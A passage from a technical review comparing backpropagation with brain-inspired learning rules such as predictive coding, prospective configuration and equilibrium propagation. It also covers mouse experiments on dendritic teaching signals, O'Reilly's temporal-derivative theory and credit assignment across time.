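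Freezing the predictions corrects the gradient but weakens the case for biological plausibility. The chain's hidden error reaches 2 because the network multiplies the output error by w2, as backpropagation does in its backward pass. Rosenbaum proves that the two procedures are algorithmically equivalent and questions whether one can then be more plausible than the other. The frozen version also has to store its forward-pass values while the live activity changes, so the timing problem returns. In Rosenbaum's experiments, the size of a prediction error did not reliably indicate a surprising feature of the input, which makes the name "predictive coding" less appealing.

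Researchers also hoped that predictive coding would run faster or use less energy than backpropagation on brain-like chips. Umais Zahid and two co-authors examined that claim critically in 2023. Citing their review, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) say in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* that it is still unclear whether such hardware could run these networks efficiently.

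When predictive coding matches backpropagation, it learns no better and usually takes more computation, so any advantage in learning has to come from the ways the two methods differ.

### Prospective configuration

Song and colleagues argue that the brain does not approximate backpropagation at all, and that earlier researchers suppressed the most useful property of these networks by weakening the target's influence or cutting the settling short. Under backpropagation, the weights change first and the activity changes as a result. In a network that settles fully, the activity first moves to a pattern that produces the right output, and the weights then change to make that pattern easier to reproduce. Song and colleagues call this prospective configuration.

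Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell. Their network has one input neuron (the sight of the river), one hidden neuron and two outputs. All the weights are 1, the input is 1, and the target is 0 for sound and 1 for smell. If the neurons are linear, one update at their learning rate of 0.2 gives the following results.

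| | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| Target | 0 | 1 |
| After one update by backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After one update by prospective configuration | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Backpropagation sends the hidden neuron an error of −1 from the sound output and no error from the smell output, which was correct. It reduces the weight from sight to the hidden neuron and the weight from the hidden neuron to sound. The smell prediction also depends on the weight from sight, so the bear now expects the smell of salmon less strongly.

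Under prospective configuration, the hidden activity settles at ⅔, a compromise between the input and the two outputs. The network then underpredicts the smell by ⅓, though it had predicted it correctly before. The learning step lowers the same two weights that backpropagation lowered, but it also raises the weight from the hidden neuron to smell, which almost cancels the damage to the smell prediction.

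Backpropagation corrected the sound by more in that one update, so the raw numbers overstate the advantage of prospective configuration. But per unit of sound corrected, backpropagation still lost 0.56 of expected smell, against 0.17 for prospective configuration. Song and colleagues measure this effect with target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the direction in which the output moved and the direction of the target. In the example, it is 0.87 for backpropagation and 0.99 for prospective configuration. They report that the learning rate hardly affects it. They also tested random linear networks with 64 neurons per layer and depths from 1 to 25. Without hidden layers, the alignment was 1. As depth increased, it dropped for backpropagation and stayed much higher for prospective configuration.

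### Tests on learning tasks

Most of the learning experiments used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of clothing in ten categories. The usual network had four layers with 32 neurons in each hidden layer. Song and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each rule separately and repeated most experiments with ten random starts.

- In a 15-layer network trained on only 60 images per category, test error fell faster under prospective configuration, and the advantage grew with depth.
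- With a weight change after every single image, as an animal might learn, prospective configuration learned faster and reached a lower final error. Backpropagation depended more on averaging over batches.
- Two tasks, each with five clothing categories, alternated every four updates for 84 updates. Prospective configuration forgot less of the task it had just left and relearned it better.
- Every 64 passes through the data, the experimenters reshuffled the meaning of five of the ten outputs. This produced a particularly large advantage for prospective configuration.
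- On three simple control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, it collected more reward over 10,000 episodes.

It also beat backpropagation with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In that test both rules changed the weights 16 times on each batch, because repeated updates sped up the settling network. The comparison is even-handed, but backpropagation normally makes one update per batch and may have done better that way.

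Song and colleagues say they chose small networks because large ones exceed 95% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under any learning rule, which leaves no difference to measure. That is reasonable for comparing rules, but it means these results can't show whether the advantage holds in networks large enough to do the task easily, which is the size engineers normally use.

Full settling makes little difference to the chain's final weights. When each weight change is tiny, the weights end at w1 = 0.92 and w2 = 2.18, compared with 0.93 and 2.15 under backpropagation.

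### Data from people and animals

Some human experiments are hard to explain if learning changes only the connections that were active when the person responded. In one of them, 24 participants moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it off course. The background was blue when the force pushed in one direction (+) and red when it pushed in the other (−). After training, the experimenters sometimes paired the red background with the + push, then measured how much participants' compensation on blue trials had changed.

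A red trial with a + push changed people's behaviour on blue trials, and by more than a blue trial with a − push did. So people did not attach the lesson only to the colour on the screen. The + push seems to have evoked the situation it used to go with.

Song and colleagues modelled this with two input neurons for the colours, two hidden neurons for the situations and two outputs for the pushes. On a red trial, the hidden neuron for the blue situation is silent. Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the activity that enters it, so the connections leaving that neuron can't change. During settling, the output for the + push raises the neuron's activity through the connection formed in training, and the neuron's connections then change. After the same training schedule as the participants, the network that settles first reproduced the pattern and the network trained by backpropagation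 did not. Each model had three fitted settings and a scaling factor with which to match four averages, so a close fit is weak evidence on its own. The failure of backpropagation is more informative, because that model had the same freedom to fit the data.

The other human study scanned 16 people as they chose between two options, one more likely to pay than the other. The better option changed occasionally. A signal in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, tracked how much reward they expected. After a loss, the signal fell if they picked the same option again and rose if they switched, as though they had taken the loss as a sign that the other option would pay. A network with a single hidden neuron reproduced this under prospective configuration, because feedback shifted that neuron's activity before learning, but backpropagation again failed to reproduce it. Song and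 colleagues report the same contrast for a conditioning experiment in which animals apparently learned about a stimulus that was absent from the trial.

These experiments are evidence that feedback can change a person's estimate of the situation before it changes what the person has learned, but they aren't evidence for predictive coding in particular. Bayesian models, which calculate the probability of each hidden situation from the evidence, had already accounted for both sets of human data. A brain might also work out the situation through its ordinary activity, using the feedback as one more input, and then change its synapses by some other rule, including one close to backpropagation.

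### Equilibrium propagation

Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced equilibrium propagation in 2017. It applies to any system that settles into a state of lowest energy, including physical ones such as networks of springs or electrical resistors. Instead of fixing the output at the target, the method adds a weak pull towards it, F = E + βC, where C is the cost (a measure of how wrong the output is) and β is a small number. The system settles once without the pull and once with it. For each weight θ, Kerjan and colleagues give the estimate

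gradient of C ≈ (1/β) × [∂F/∂θ with the pull − ∂F/∂θ without it],

which becomes exact as β goes to zero. Each weight thus needs only a comparison between two settled states, and nothing has to calculate derivatives layer by layer.

In a predictive coding network, the state without the pull is the forward pass, where every error is zero, so the second term disappears and one settled state is enough. For the chain with β = 0.01, this gives changes of 1.905 and 0.494 for the two weights, compared with 2 and 0.5 for backpropagation. With β = −0.01, which pushes the output away from the target, the changes are 2.105 and 0.504. The centred scheme averages the two results, giving 2.005 and 0.499, and is much more accurate because their deviations from backpropagation nearly cancel.

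In equilibrium propagation, the output stays free to move. If the network instead holds the output at a point slightly nearer the target, the weight changes do not in general follow the gradient of any cost, even in the limit of a tiny displacement. This problem does not appear in the chain because it has a single output, so the displacement only shrinks the weight changes to a fifth.

Equilibrium propagation also suggests how a brain could do without separate error neurons, because a neuron's own activity can carry the error as a change from its value without the pull. In the chain, the pull with β = 0.01 moves the hidden activity from 0.5 to 0.519. Dividing this change by β gives 1.905, close to the error of 2 that backpropagation would deliver.

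*Backpropagation and the brain* (2020) proposes that feedback pushes neurons towards activity that gives a better output, and that a synapse learns from the difference between its neuron's activity with and without that push. On this view, predictive coding, equilibrium propagation and several other methods are different ways of producing and reading the difference. The hypothesis is easier to satisfy than exact backpropagation because the push need only help on average, but a synapse must still tell the two activities apart. Millidge and colleagues object that methods with two phases must store information from one phase to the next. The difference might instead appear as a rapid change over time, as the temporal derivative theory of cortical learning holds, or between two parts of one cell.

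### From five layers to ImageNet

Predictive coding that settles fully loses accuracy in deep networks. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (Qi, Forasassi and colleagues, 2025) compared it with backpropagation on CIFAR-10. In a five-layer convolutional network, standard predictive coding reached 88.0% accuracy, against 89.4% for backpropagation. With seven layers it reached 84.6%, against 89.9% for backpropagation, and with ten layers 72.8%, against 92.2%. The cause seems to be that errors build up near the output, leaving the first layers with orders of magnitude less energy and so little to learn from.

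Qi and colleagues combined three remedies. They boosted the error in each layer when it first arrived, and they computed the weight changes from the settled activity and the original forward-pass predictions. They also changed batch normalization, a standard technique that rescales each layer's activity, so that its stored averages stayed fixed during settling. With the first two remedies, the ten-layer network reached 92.1%. Much of the improvement comes from using the forward-pass predictions. This brings the rule closer to backpropagation, which predictive coding matches when its predictions are frozen. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that storing the forward-pass predictions makes the method less biologically plausible.

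Their largest test was a 15-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 categories. Kerjan and colleagues then trained a predictive coding network on the full ImageNet by equilibrium propagation, using the centred scheme. The figures below give the proportion of test images for which the network's first choice was wrong.

| Network and task | Backpropagation | Settling method | Gap in points |
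|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 15 layers, Tiny ImageNet | 55.5% | 57.5% | 2.0 |
| The same with batch normalization | 46.8% | 47.0% | 0.2 |
| Kerjan and colleagues, 10 layers, ImageNet | 32.4% | 33.8% | 1.5 |
| The same with connections that skip layers | 32.4% | 33.9% | 1.5 |

Standard predictive coding, without the remedies, misclassified 77% of Tiny ImageNet images. On ImageNet, the top-five error (the share of images for which the right category is not among the network's five guesses) was 13.2% for equilibrium propagation and 12.2% for backpropagation.

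This is a strong result for equilibrium propagation as a way of computing gradients, but it provides little support for prospective configuration, because Kerjan and colleagues achieved it by making the pull on the output very weak, the regime that Song and colleagues call unnatural. In a five-layer network, any β between 0.0002 and 0.1 worked about equally well. They also compared a weak pull with the more traditional method of displacing the output, on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The weak pull performed clearly better, but only with the cross-entropy cost, which scores the probability assigned to the right category. It had no such advantage with squared error, so the gain came from being able to choose the cost. They simulated all of this on ordinary graphics processors, and the physical systems that researchers have trained by equilibrium propagation are still very small.

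### Very deep, very wide, and transformers

Predictive coding can now train very deep networks on easy tasks. In *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, Innocenti (2025) trained residual networks with more than 100 layers by rescaling their connections according to the network's width and depth. Residual networks have connections that carry activity past each layer. Innocenti calls the performance competitive, but the tasks were simple image classification, on which many methods do well. The thesis also shows that when the network settles fully, predictive coding behaves like an optimizer that uses some information about the curvature of the loss, although each synapse uses only local signals. The supposed advantages, such as faster training, have not appeared consistently.

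*On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) explains part of that inconsistency. For linear networks with one output, it uses the fact that the energy left after settling equals the ordinary loss divided by a factor s that depends on the weights. With one hidden layer, s is 1 plus the sum of the squared output weights. In the chain, s is 1 + 2² = 5, so the energy settled at 0.1 when the loss was 0.5.

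Replacing the chain's hidden neuron with N copies, each with an outgoing weight of 2/N, keeps the output the same and changes the factor to 1 + 4/N. With 100 hidden neurons the factor is 1.04, so settling removes only about 4% of the output error, and the network learns on almost the same loss as backpropagation.

Innocenti and colleagues prove that this happens generally in linear networks whose weights are scaled so that training stays stable and the hidden layers keep learning. The relative difference between the two gradients shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width. They also find that one known advantage of predictive coding, a quicker escape from flat regions of the loss, occurs in networks deeper than they are wide and becomes unstable as those networks grow. The paper leaves open whether other ways of scaling the weights might preserve a difference.

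If the result extends to the networks people use in practice, a large predictive coding network has much the same inductive bias as one trained by backpropagation, and there is little reason to expect it to learn different algorithms. That would weaken the case for prospective configuration in large machines and support the idea that the brain approximates backpropagation. Innocenti and colleagues point out that the cortex is far wider than it is deep, with some 5,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and six layers. This comparison is suggestive at best, because a signal that crosses several cortical areas passes through more than six stages, and the proof covers only linear networks.

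Their experiments go beyond linear networks. They measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients in 32-layer residual networks, a 10-layer convolutional network on ImageNet, and a small 12-block transformer trained to predict characters in Shakespeare's text. In all three, the similarity came close to 1 when the network was much wider than deep and had time to settle.

The transformer result is the weakest evidence that predictive coding scales. Every network in these experiments trained for only 100 steps, which is enough to compare gradients but not the accuracy of finished models. The deepest networks needed up to 100,000 settling steps. According to one estimate the paper cites, predictive coding matches backpropagation's speed on graphics processors only when the number of settling steps is about equal to the number of layers. Attention, the operation by which a transformer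 compares every position in a text with the others, isn't local, so even a fully trained transformer of this kind would need a different form of attention to serve as a model of local learning in the brain.

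## Teaching signals measured in the cortex

A researcher can read the error that reaches every neuron in a computer model, but in an animal it is hard even to know what to look for, because a correct teaching signal depends on what the neuron should have done. For almost any natural skill, nobody knows that. In an account by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the neuroscientist Valerio Francioni gives the example of piano lessons. Researchers could record brain activity changing as the player improved, but they would not know which neurons' activity to raise or lower to improve the playing.

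Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by writing their own rule to connect a few neurons to a screen. A vectorized signal is fitted to each neuron's role, while a scalar signal is the same for all neurons. The numbers that follow come from the January 2025 preprint. *Nature* published the study in February 2026.

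### A task with a known answer

Six mice with their heads held still watched a striped pattern that could take seven angles, from vertical (0 degrees) to horizontal (90 degrees). The angle depended on the average activity of one group of four or five neurons, called P+, minus the average activity of another group of the same size, called P−. More P+ activity turned the stripes towards the horizontal target, and more P− activity turned them away from it. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got a drop of sugar water.

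The controlling neurons were all pyramidal neurons in layer 5, deep in the cortex. Each has a long apical dendrite, an input branch that reaches almost to the brain's surface. The researchers chose neurons with clear signals and randomly divided them between the two groups. The groups were intermingled and equally active at first, so a mouse could not succeed by raising the activity of a whole patch of cortex. The researchers set the difficulty so that activity like the mouse's usual activity would succeed about half the time. Mice succeeded on 63% of trials over the first eight days and on 80% over the next six. P− neurons became less active, while P+ neurons stayed about as active as before.

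The two groups of neurons pose the same problem as the two chains whose first connections looked alike but needed opposite changes. The experimenters' software determined whether each neuron's effect was positive or negative, so the brain could discover this only through experience.

Learning the task does not require vectorized signals. A broadcast reward that reinforced each neuron's recent activity would also make the two groups' activity diverge, though probably slowly. So Francioni and colleagues looked for vectorized signals directly.

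### Comparing the dendrite with the cell body

Several theories hold that ordinary input arrives near the cell body and feedback arrives at the far end of the apical dendrite. The brain could then keep the two apart by location and would not need separate forward and backward phases. To test this, the researchers filmed a protein that glows when calcium enters an active neuron. They recorded 15 times a second at two points on each neuron, one near the top of the dendrite's trunk and one low on the trunk as a stand-in for the cell body.

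Most events appeared at both points, but their relative sizes varied. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicted the size of the dendritic event from the size of the event at the cell body. The soma-dendrite residual is the actual size of the dendritic event minus the predicted size. If the line predicts 3.0, an event of 3.6 has a residual of +0.6 and is amplified, while an event of 2.5 has a residual of −0.5 and is attenuated. The residual has no linear relation to the size of the cell body's event, so it can carry information of its own.

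A simple classifier then tested what that information was.

| What the classifier predicted | Data it used | Accuracy | Accuracy with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an event would be amplified or attenuated | Surrounding neurons' activity in the 2 seconds before | 61% | 50% |
| Whether a trial had succeeded | Residuals in the 2 seconds after it ended | 63% | 52% |
| Whether a trial was about to succeed | Residuals in the 2 seconds before it ended | 57% | 49% |

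These effects are modest, and the 61% is probably inflated because it covers only the roughly one in five neurons for which the classifier's confidence tracked the size of the residual. The last row matters most for learning, because the information was present before any reward. But the neurons also reach the required activity in the final seconds of a successful trial, so the residuals might simply reflect that state of the network.

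### Opposite signs in the two groups

Francioni and colleagues found that the residuals of the two groups moved in opposite directions as the stripes approached the target or moved away from it, which is the pattern a vectorized signal would produce. A scalar signal would make them rise and fall together. The table gives the average residuals in standard deviations.

| | P+ neurons | P− neurons |
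|---|---|---|
| Stripes moving towards the target | 0.005 | −0.14 |
| Stripes moving away from the target | −0.10 | 0.05 |

The pattern appeared in all six mice, and it held when the researchers kept only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both kinds of period. The agreement across mice is better evidence than the very small p-values, which probably overstate the certainty. The comparison in the top row lists 292 P+ and 240 P− neurons, but six mice with at most five neurons per group have at most 30 of each. The counts must therefore include the same neurons on many days, and repeated measurements of one neuron are not independent.

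Neighbouring neurons that had no effect on the stripes showed the same pattern if their activity was correlated with that of P+ or P− neurons. This would be expected if the brain, which has no access to the experimenters' list, infers a neuron's role from the neurons it fires with. It would also be expected if the residual only reflects which set of neurons is currently active and is not a teaching signal.

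The signals also differ from backpropagation's in that they tracked the change in the error, not the error itself. A trial ends when the stripes reach the target, so until then the output is always on the same side of it. Backpropagation would therefore push P+ up and P− down throughout the trial, and harder when the target was further away. The measured residuals instead changed sign according to whether the stripes were getting closer. If both kinds of period count equally, the average residuals of P+ and P− are almost identical, at about −0.05.

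If synapses strengthened whenever their dendrite was amplified, synapses onto P− neurons would strengthen while the mouse was doing badly, which is the wrong direction. Such a rule could still work if different inputs were active in good and bad periods, but the experiment did not follow individual synapses. Francioni and colleagues report that the signals were related to later changes in the neurons' activity, but they leave open how much the signals alter synapses and how much they contribute to ongoing computation.

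### Blocking the signals

In a second set of mice, apparently four judging by the number of sessions, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory neurons that carry the genetic marker NDNF. These neurons are in layer 1, the outermost layer of the cortex, and inhibit the outer parts of the apical dendrites. With the light on, the P+ and P− residuals no longer differed, and the classifier could no longer distinguish successful trials from failures. The mice succeeded on 51% of trials early in training and 56% later, neither clearly better than chance.

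This links the dendrites to learning more directly than the recordings do, but the light also reduced the rate of events at the cell body nearly fivefold. The researchers recalibrated the task with the light on to keep the target within reach. Even so, neurons that fire less often have fewer chances to change their synapses by any rule, and fewer events also make the signals harder to detect. A control that reduced firing by the same amount while sparing the dendrites would help separate these effects from the dendrites' role in learning.

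Even on a cautious reading, this is the best evidence so far that the cortex contains signed signals that differ between neurons according to their role. The source of these signals is unknown, but Francioni and colleagues list feedback from higher areas, chemicals such as dopamine, and the local circuit as possibilities. They also do not know whether each area computes its own errors or receives them from the areas above, as in backpropagation. Scheib et al. (2026) suggest that rapid learning may depend on how layer 5 neurons combine signals in their apical dendrites.

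### O'Reilly's two phases

Randall O'Reilly, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Davis, argues in *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026) that the neocortex approximates backpropagation without needing separate error signals. The neocortex is the layered sheet that makes up most of the mammalian cortex. He says any theory of cortical learning must approximate an algorithm that scales to human-level intelligence, run on known circuits, and have a chemical mechanism at the synapse. He argues that only one theory meets all three requirements, a conclusion he calls "deliberately provocative".

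In O'Reilly's theory, the network first settles into a prediction of what will happen next and then into a state that reflects the actual outcome. Each neuron's error is its activity in the second phase minus its activity in the first, much as in equilibrium propagation. He also proposes where the two phases come from.

He places their origin in the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. The pulvinar receives many inputs of ordinary strength from higher cortical areas, and these produce the prediction. It also receives a few very strong inputs from layer 5 neurons in lower areas, which fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and are otherwise silent. While they are silent, activity in the pulvinar reflects the prediction, and when they fire it reflects the outcome. The pulvinar sends both states, one after the other, back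 to the areas that made the prediction, without subtracting one from the other. A full cycle takes about 200 milliseconds. For example, activity in the first visual area would train the predictions of the second.

O'Reilly describes the settling as a powerful form of search, meaning that the network moves towards an interpretation consistent with both its input and its expectations. This is a looser sense of search than comparing candidate plans against a goal, and a network could do it without being able to plan.

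The theory requires a chemical process at the synapse that responds to change. O'Reilly proposes that this process involves two enzymes driven by the same calcium signal, CaMKII, which promotes strengthening, and DAPK1, which promotes weakening. If CaMKII responds faster than DAPK1, the difference between them approximates the direction of change.

Suppose, for illustration, that the fast process averages activity over about 50 milliseconds and the slow one over about 200, and that both have settled at a firing rate of 25 spikes per second (25 Hz). If the rate jumps to 50 Hz, after 100 milliseconds the fast average is 46.6 Hz and the slow one is 34.8 Hz, a difference of +11.8 Hz. A drop from a settled 50 Hz to 25 Hz gives −11.8 Hz after the same time, and a steady rate gives zero. O'Reilly predicts this difference in speed, but nobody has yet shown that it is the mechanism.

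### The slice experiment

Jang, Flores and colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested whether synapses respond to change in this way in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026). They used slices of hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, from mice 16 to 18 days old. They stimulated the fibres leading to a neuron at 25 or 50 Hz while injecting a matching low or high current into the neuron. Each 200-millisecond burst had two halves, standing for prediction and outcome, and each neuron received ten bursts. Half an hour later, the researchers compared the synapses' response with its starting value.

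The theory's learning rule is ΔW = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻, where x and y are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, and the superscripts + and − mark the outcome and prediction phases. The usual alternative, a Hebbian rule, strengthens synapses according to the joint activity of the two neurons. The table applies both rules as if each neuron fired at exactly the stated rate.

| Firing rate, first half → second half | Outcome product minus prediction product | Sum of the two products (Hebbian) | Measured strength (1 = no change) | Neurons |
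|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 → 50 Hz | +1,875 | 3,125 | 1.42 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 50 → 25 Hz | −1,875 | 3,125 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 18 |
| 25 → 25 Hz | 0 | 1,250 | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 50 → 50 Hz | 0 | 5,000 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 11 |

The conditions in the first two rows had the same total activity in a different order, but one strengthened the synapses and the other weakened them. A rule based only on total activity cannot explain this difference. It would also predict the most strengthening at a steady 50 Hz, which produced little or none.

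The results for the steady conditions are less certain than those for the other two. The ± values are standard errors, and two standard errors above the 25 Hz average is 1.42, the same as the average for the rising condition. Jang and colleagues found no significant change at 25 Hz, but with 12 neurons they could have missed a moderate one. The receiving neurons also often fired more slowly than intended. In all four conditions, every burst began and ended in silence, so it contained a large rise and a large fall. A synapse that follows O'Reilly's rule must somehow ignore or cancel those two changes and respond only to any change in the middle.

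The result shows that synapses in one part of the hippocampus can respond to a change lasting a fraction of a second. It doesn't show whether neocortical synapses do the same, or whether such changes carry errors in a living animal. The experiment stimulated brain slices at two rates and involved no predictions or outcomes.

For rules in which the error arrives as a separate signal, *On Biologically Plausible Learning in Continuous Time* (2025) reports that, in its models, a synapse learns correctly only when its input and the error overlap in time. For a constant input, learning weakens steadily as the error's delay approaches the length of the stimulus. Jang and colleagues kept the sending fibres active in both halves, so the overlap was complete. An experiment in which the input stopped before the outcome arrived would be a harder test of O'Reilly's rule.

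### Does only backpropagation scale?

O'Reilly's first test rules out most of his rivals. He says no other learning method comes close to backpropagation in capability and calls the matter an "open-and-shut case". If this means that no method far from the gradient has matched backpropagation on hard tasks, the evidence mostly supports him. On ImageNet, the methods that came closest to backpropagation also estimated the gradient well. On handwritten digits, Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, found that a Hebbian rule with no feedback between layers produced neurons that responded selectively but classified images poorly. Many of these neurons had learned something close to the average image of a digit.

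The absence of large networks trained by other rules is weaker evidence, because it is partly due to the chips available, which the cortex does not use. Some of the cortex's abilities might also come from inherited wiring, in which case its learning rule would not need to do everything that backpropagation does in a language model.

Max and colleagues trained some networks well even though the networks' weight changes pointed up to 90 degrees away from those of a network trained by backpropagation, so close agreement with backpropagation is not always necessary. Their tasks were far smaller than ImageNet, so this provides little evidence about scaling.

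The premise is also a problem for O'Reilly's own theory, since an approximation to backpropagation does not necessarily perform as well as backpropagation itself. His group has built spiking networks that learn many tasks from cognitive science, but this does not show that they can match backpropagation at scale. The closest support is the ImageNet result for equilibrium propagation, which relied on a very weak pull and enough time to settle. The pulvinar's outcome signal comes from unusually strong inputs and has about 100 milliseconds to act. The signal's effect on the cortex may be weaker than its effect on the pulvinar, but nobody has shown that learning under those conditions scales as well.

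### Error neurons and dendrites

In each area of Max and colleagues' model, neurons in layers 2 and 3 carry errors, and neurons in layer 5 represent the stimulus. Errors pass from area to area through the error neurons, which also deliver them to nearby representation neurons. A synapse onto a representation neuron changes according to the difference between the voltage at the cell body and the voltage predicted from one of the neuron's dendrites. Signaling and learning happen continuously, with no separate phases.

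Max and colleagues compared this error-neuron model with two others in which each neuron computes its error in a dendrite, by subtracting local inhibition from feedback. The task was to imitate a random network of the same size, which becomes harder as areas are added. The error-neuron model performed about as well as backpropagation, while the other two did worse when errors had to cross more than two areas. Max and colleagues attribute this to imperfect inhibition. For example, if feedback is 100 and inhibition is 95, the remaining 5 is treated as an error even when there is none, and it is passed on to the next area.

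The model leaves the sign problem unsolved, because its simulated error neurons can send negative signals. To save computation, the researchers also set the feedback weights to noisy copies of the forward weights instead of training them. Small shifts in the error neurons' baseline activity disrupted training because they changed the sign of some errors. But the representation neurons tolerated much larger variation.

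O'Reilly rejects separate error neurons, citing reviews that found no significant evidence of the segregated pathways such neurons would need. The mismatch recordings that Max and colleagues cite do not settle the dispute. Jang and colleagues accept that unexpected stimuli produce stronger responses but suggest that much of this is explained by adaptation, in which neurons respond less to continuing input. Both sides accept that the responses occur but disagree about whether the neurons producing them are a distinct population that carries error signals.

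Dendritic target propagation, a model by Galloni and colleagues, is one of the models that compute errors in dendrites. Local inhibitory neurons learn to cancel the feedback that normally reaches each excitatory neuron's dendrite. In the chain with weights 0.5 and 2, the output of 1 sends feedback of 2 to the hidden neuron through a feedback weight of 2, and learned inhibition of −2 cancels it. When the teaching signal raises the output to its target of 2, the feedback rises to 4 but the inhibition stays at −2. This leaves +2 in the dendrite, the same size as the error signal that backpropagation would deliver.

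The dendritic signal both changes the synapses and raises the neuron's activity, which passes the correction down to the next layer. The model by Galloni and colleagues separates excitatory from inhibitory neurons, and it still worked when the forward and feedback weights started out different and were learned independently. It worked poorly when the inputs to the inhibitory neurons stayed random, because those neurons could not learn to cancel the feedback. The reported task is digit classification, and the teaching signal arrives only after the network has settled. This model was not in the comparison by Max and colleagues, but it depends on the same accurate cancellation.

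### Bursts and targets

Payeur and colleagues (2021), in *Burst-dependent synaptic plasticity can coordinate learning in hierarchical circuits*, proposed that a neuron could carry ordinary information and a teaching signal at once through the pattern of its spikes. In their model, feedback to the apical dendrite changes how often the neuron fires rapid bursts instead of single spikes, and the frequency of bursts determines whether synapses strengthen or weaken. The mouse experiment neither confirms nor excludes this, because its calcium recordings, made 15 times a second, cannot resolve the spikes within a burst.

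In target learning, as in prospective configuration, feedback first moves a neuron to the activity it should have had, and its synapses then learn to reproduce that activity. Max and colleagues cite an analysis by Aceituno and colleagues in which layer 5 neurons in living animals behaved more like target learning than backpropagation. Max and colleagues can reproduce either behaviour by adjusting how strongly the error neurons drive their neighbours. Francioni and colleagues also say that their data may fit difference target propagation, a related method. If the evidence that feedback strongly changes activity holds up, it would count against theories that rely on feedback having a barely perceptible effect.

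### Measurements that would separate the theories

| Proposal | Where the teaching signal should appear | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal derivatives | In the same neuron, as a change within a cycle of about 200 ms | Learning to predict survives without the pulvinar's bursting input |
| Error neurons | In separate cells, probably in layers 2 and 3 | Learning survives without connections from those cells to layer 5 |
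| Dendritic target propagation | In the apical dendrite, as feedback that inhibition has not cancelled | Inhibition never comes to match familiar feedback |
| Burst rules | In the proportion of bursts among a neuron's spikes | Neurons with opposite roles have the same proportion throughout learning |
| Target learning | In the cell body, as a large shift in firing | Firing barely moves when feedback arrives |

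The dendritic residuals fit dendritic theories best, but they are not conclusive. Max and colleagues point out that their own model can also accommodate them if errors and ordinary signals both arrive in the apical dendrite. The two-second windows in the mouse experiment are also far too long to show whether activity changes in a 200-millisecond cycle. Francioni and O'Reilly both write about derivatives, but Francioni means a change in the mouse's distance from its goal, while O'Reilly means a change in a neuron's own activity.

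O'Reilly allows for another, faster form of plasticity in layer 5 output neurons, which works over seconds and depends on signals in the outer dendrites. The signals that Francioni and colleagues found might belong to that process. If so, they would be weak evidence about how the rest of the cortex learns. Similar recordings from other layers would help settle the question.

Max and colleagues suggest adding the same amount of noise to layers 2 and 3 and to layer 5. Their model predicts that noise in layers 2 and 3 would damage learning much more. It also predicts that an error neuron goes silent when the corresponding representation neuron is already firing at its maximum, because a change in that neuron's input would no longer alter its output. Testing the temporal-derivative theory requires repeating the slice experiment in the neocortex and varying the activity of the sending and receiving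 neurons separately. Direct measurements of how fast CaMKII and DAPK1 respond would test the proposed chemistry.

The brain-computer interface could also provide a sharper test of vectorized signals. After a mouse has learned the task, experimenters could swap the P+ and P− labels in the software without changing anything else. If the residuals guide the neurons' learning, their pattern should reverse before the neurons' activity does. If they only reflect current activity, their pattern should reverse at the same time or later. Imaging individual synapses on the same neurons would then show whether amplified events occur before the synapses strengthen.

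The hardest test would be to measure teaching signals in another area, in neurons that influence the P+ and P− neurons but do not control the stripes directly. These neurons correspond to those in a network's earlier layers, whose correct signals depend on connections in later layers. Finding signals with the right signs there would be much stronger evidence that the cortex does something like backpropagation across areas.

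## Assigning credit across time without replaying the past

A mouse in the brain-computer interface task could spend up to 28 seconds turning the stripes before it got sugar water. To learn from the reward, its brain had to assign credit to particular moments as well as particular neurons. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (2023) notes that most theories that derive synaptic changes from an objective deal only with credit across neurons. Credit across time matters most in recurrent networks, which contain loops. The loops let a network work on a problem for several steps before it answers, which is one way to carry out a search.

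### Backpropagation through time

Engineers usually train a recurrent network by treating it as a very deep feedforward one. They make a copy of every neuron for each time step, connect successive copies with the same weights, and run backpropagation through the result. Suppose a neuron's activity starts at 1 and passes around a loop with a weight of 0.5. After three steps the activity is 0.125. If the target is 1.125, the error is −1, and backpropagation works backward from the last step.

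| Step | Activity entering the connection | Error at the end of the step | Contribution to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The contributions add up to a gradient of −0.75. The network has to store the activities 1, 0.5 and 0.25 until the error arrives and then use them in reverse order. Real tasks can need far more storage. In *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026), an episode of 500 control steps, each containing ten smaller steps, becomes a chain of 5,000 stages.

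*Local online learning in recurrent networks with random feedback* describes the standard training methods as nonlocal and acausal. They are acausal because the error signal for a given moment depends on later errors. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, consider it very unlikely that the brain uses backpropagation through time, because of the storage and separate backward pass it needs.

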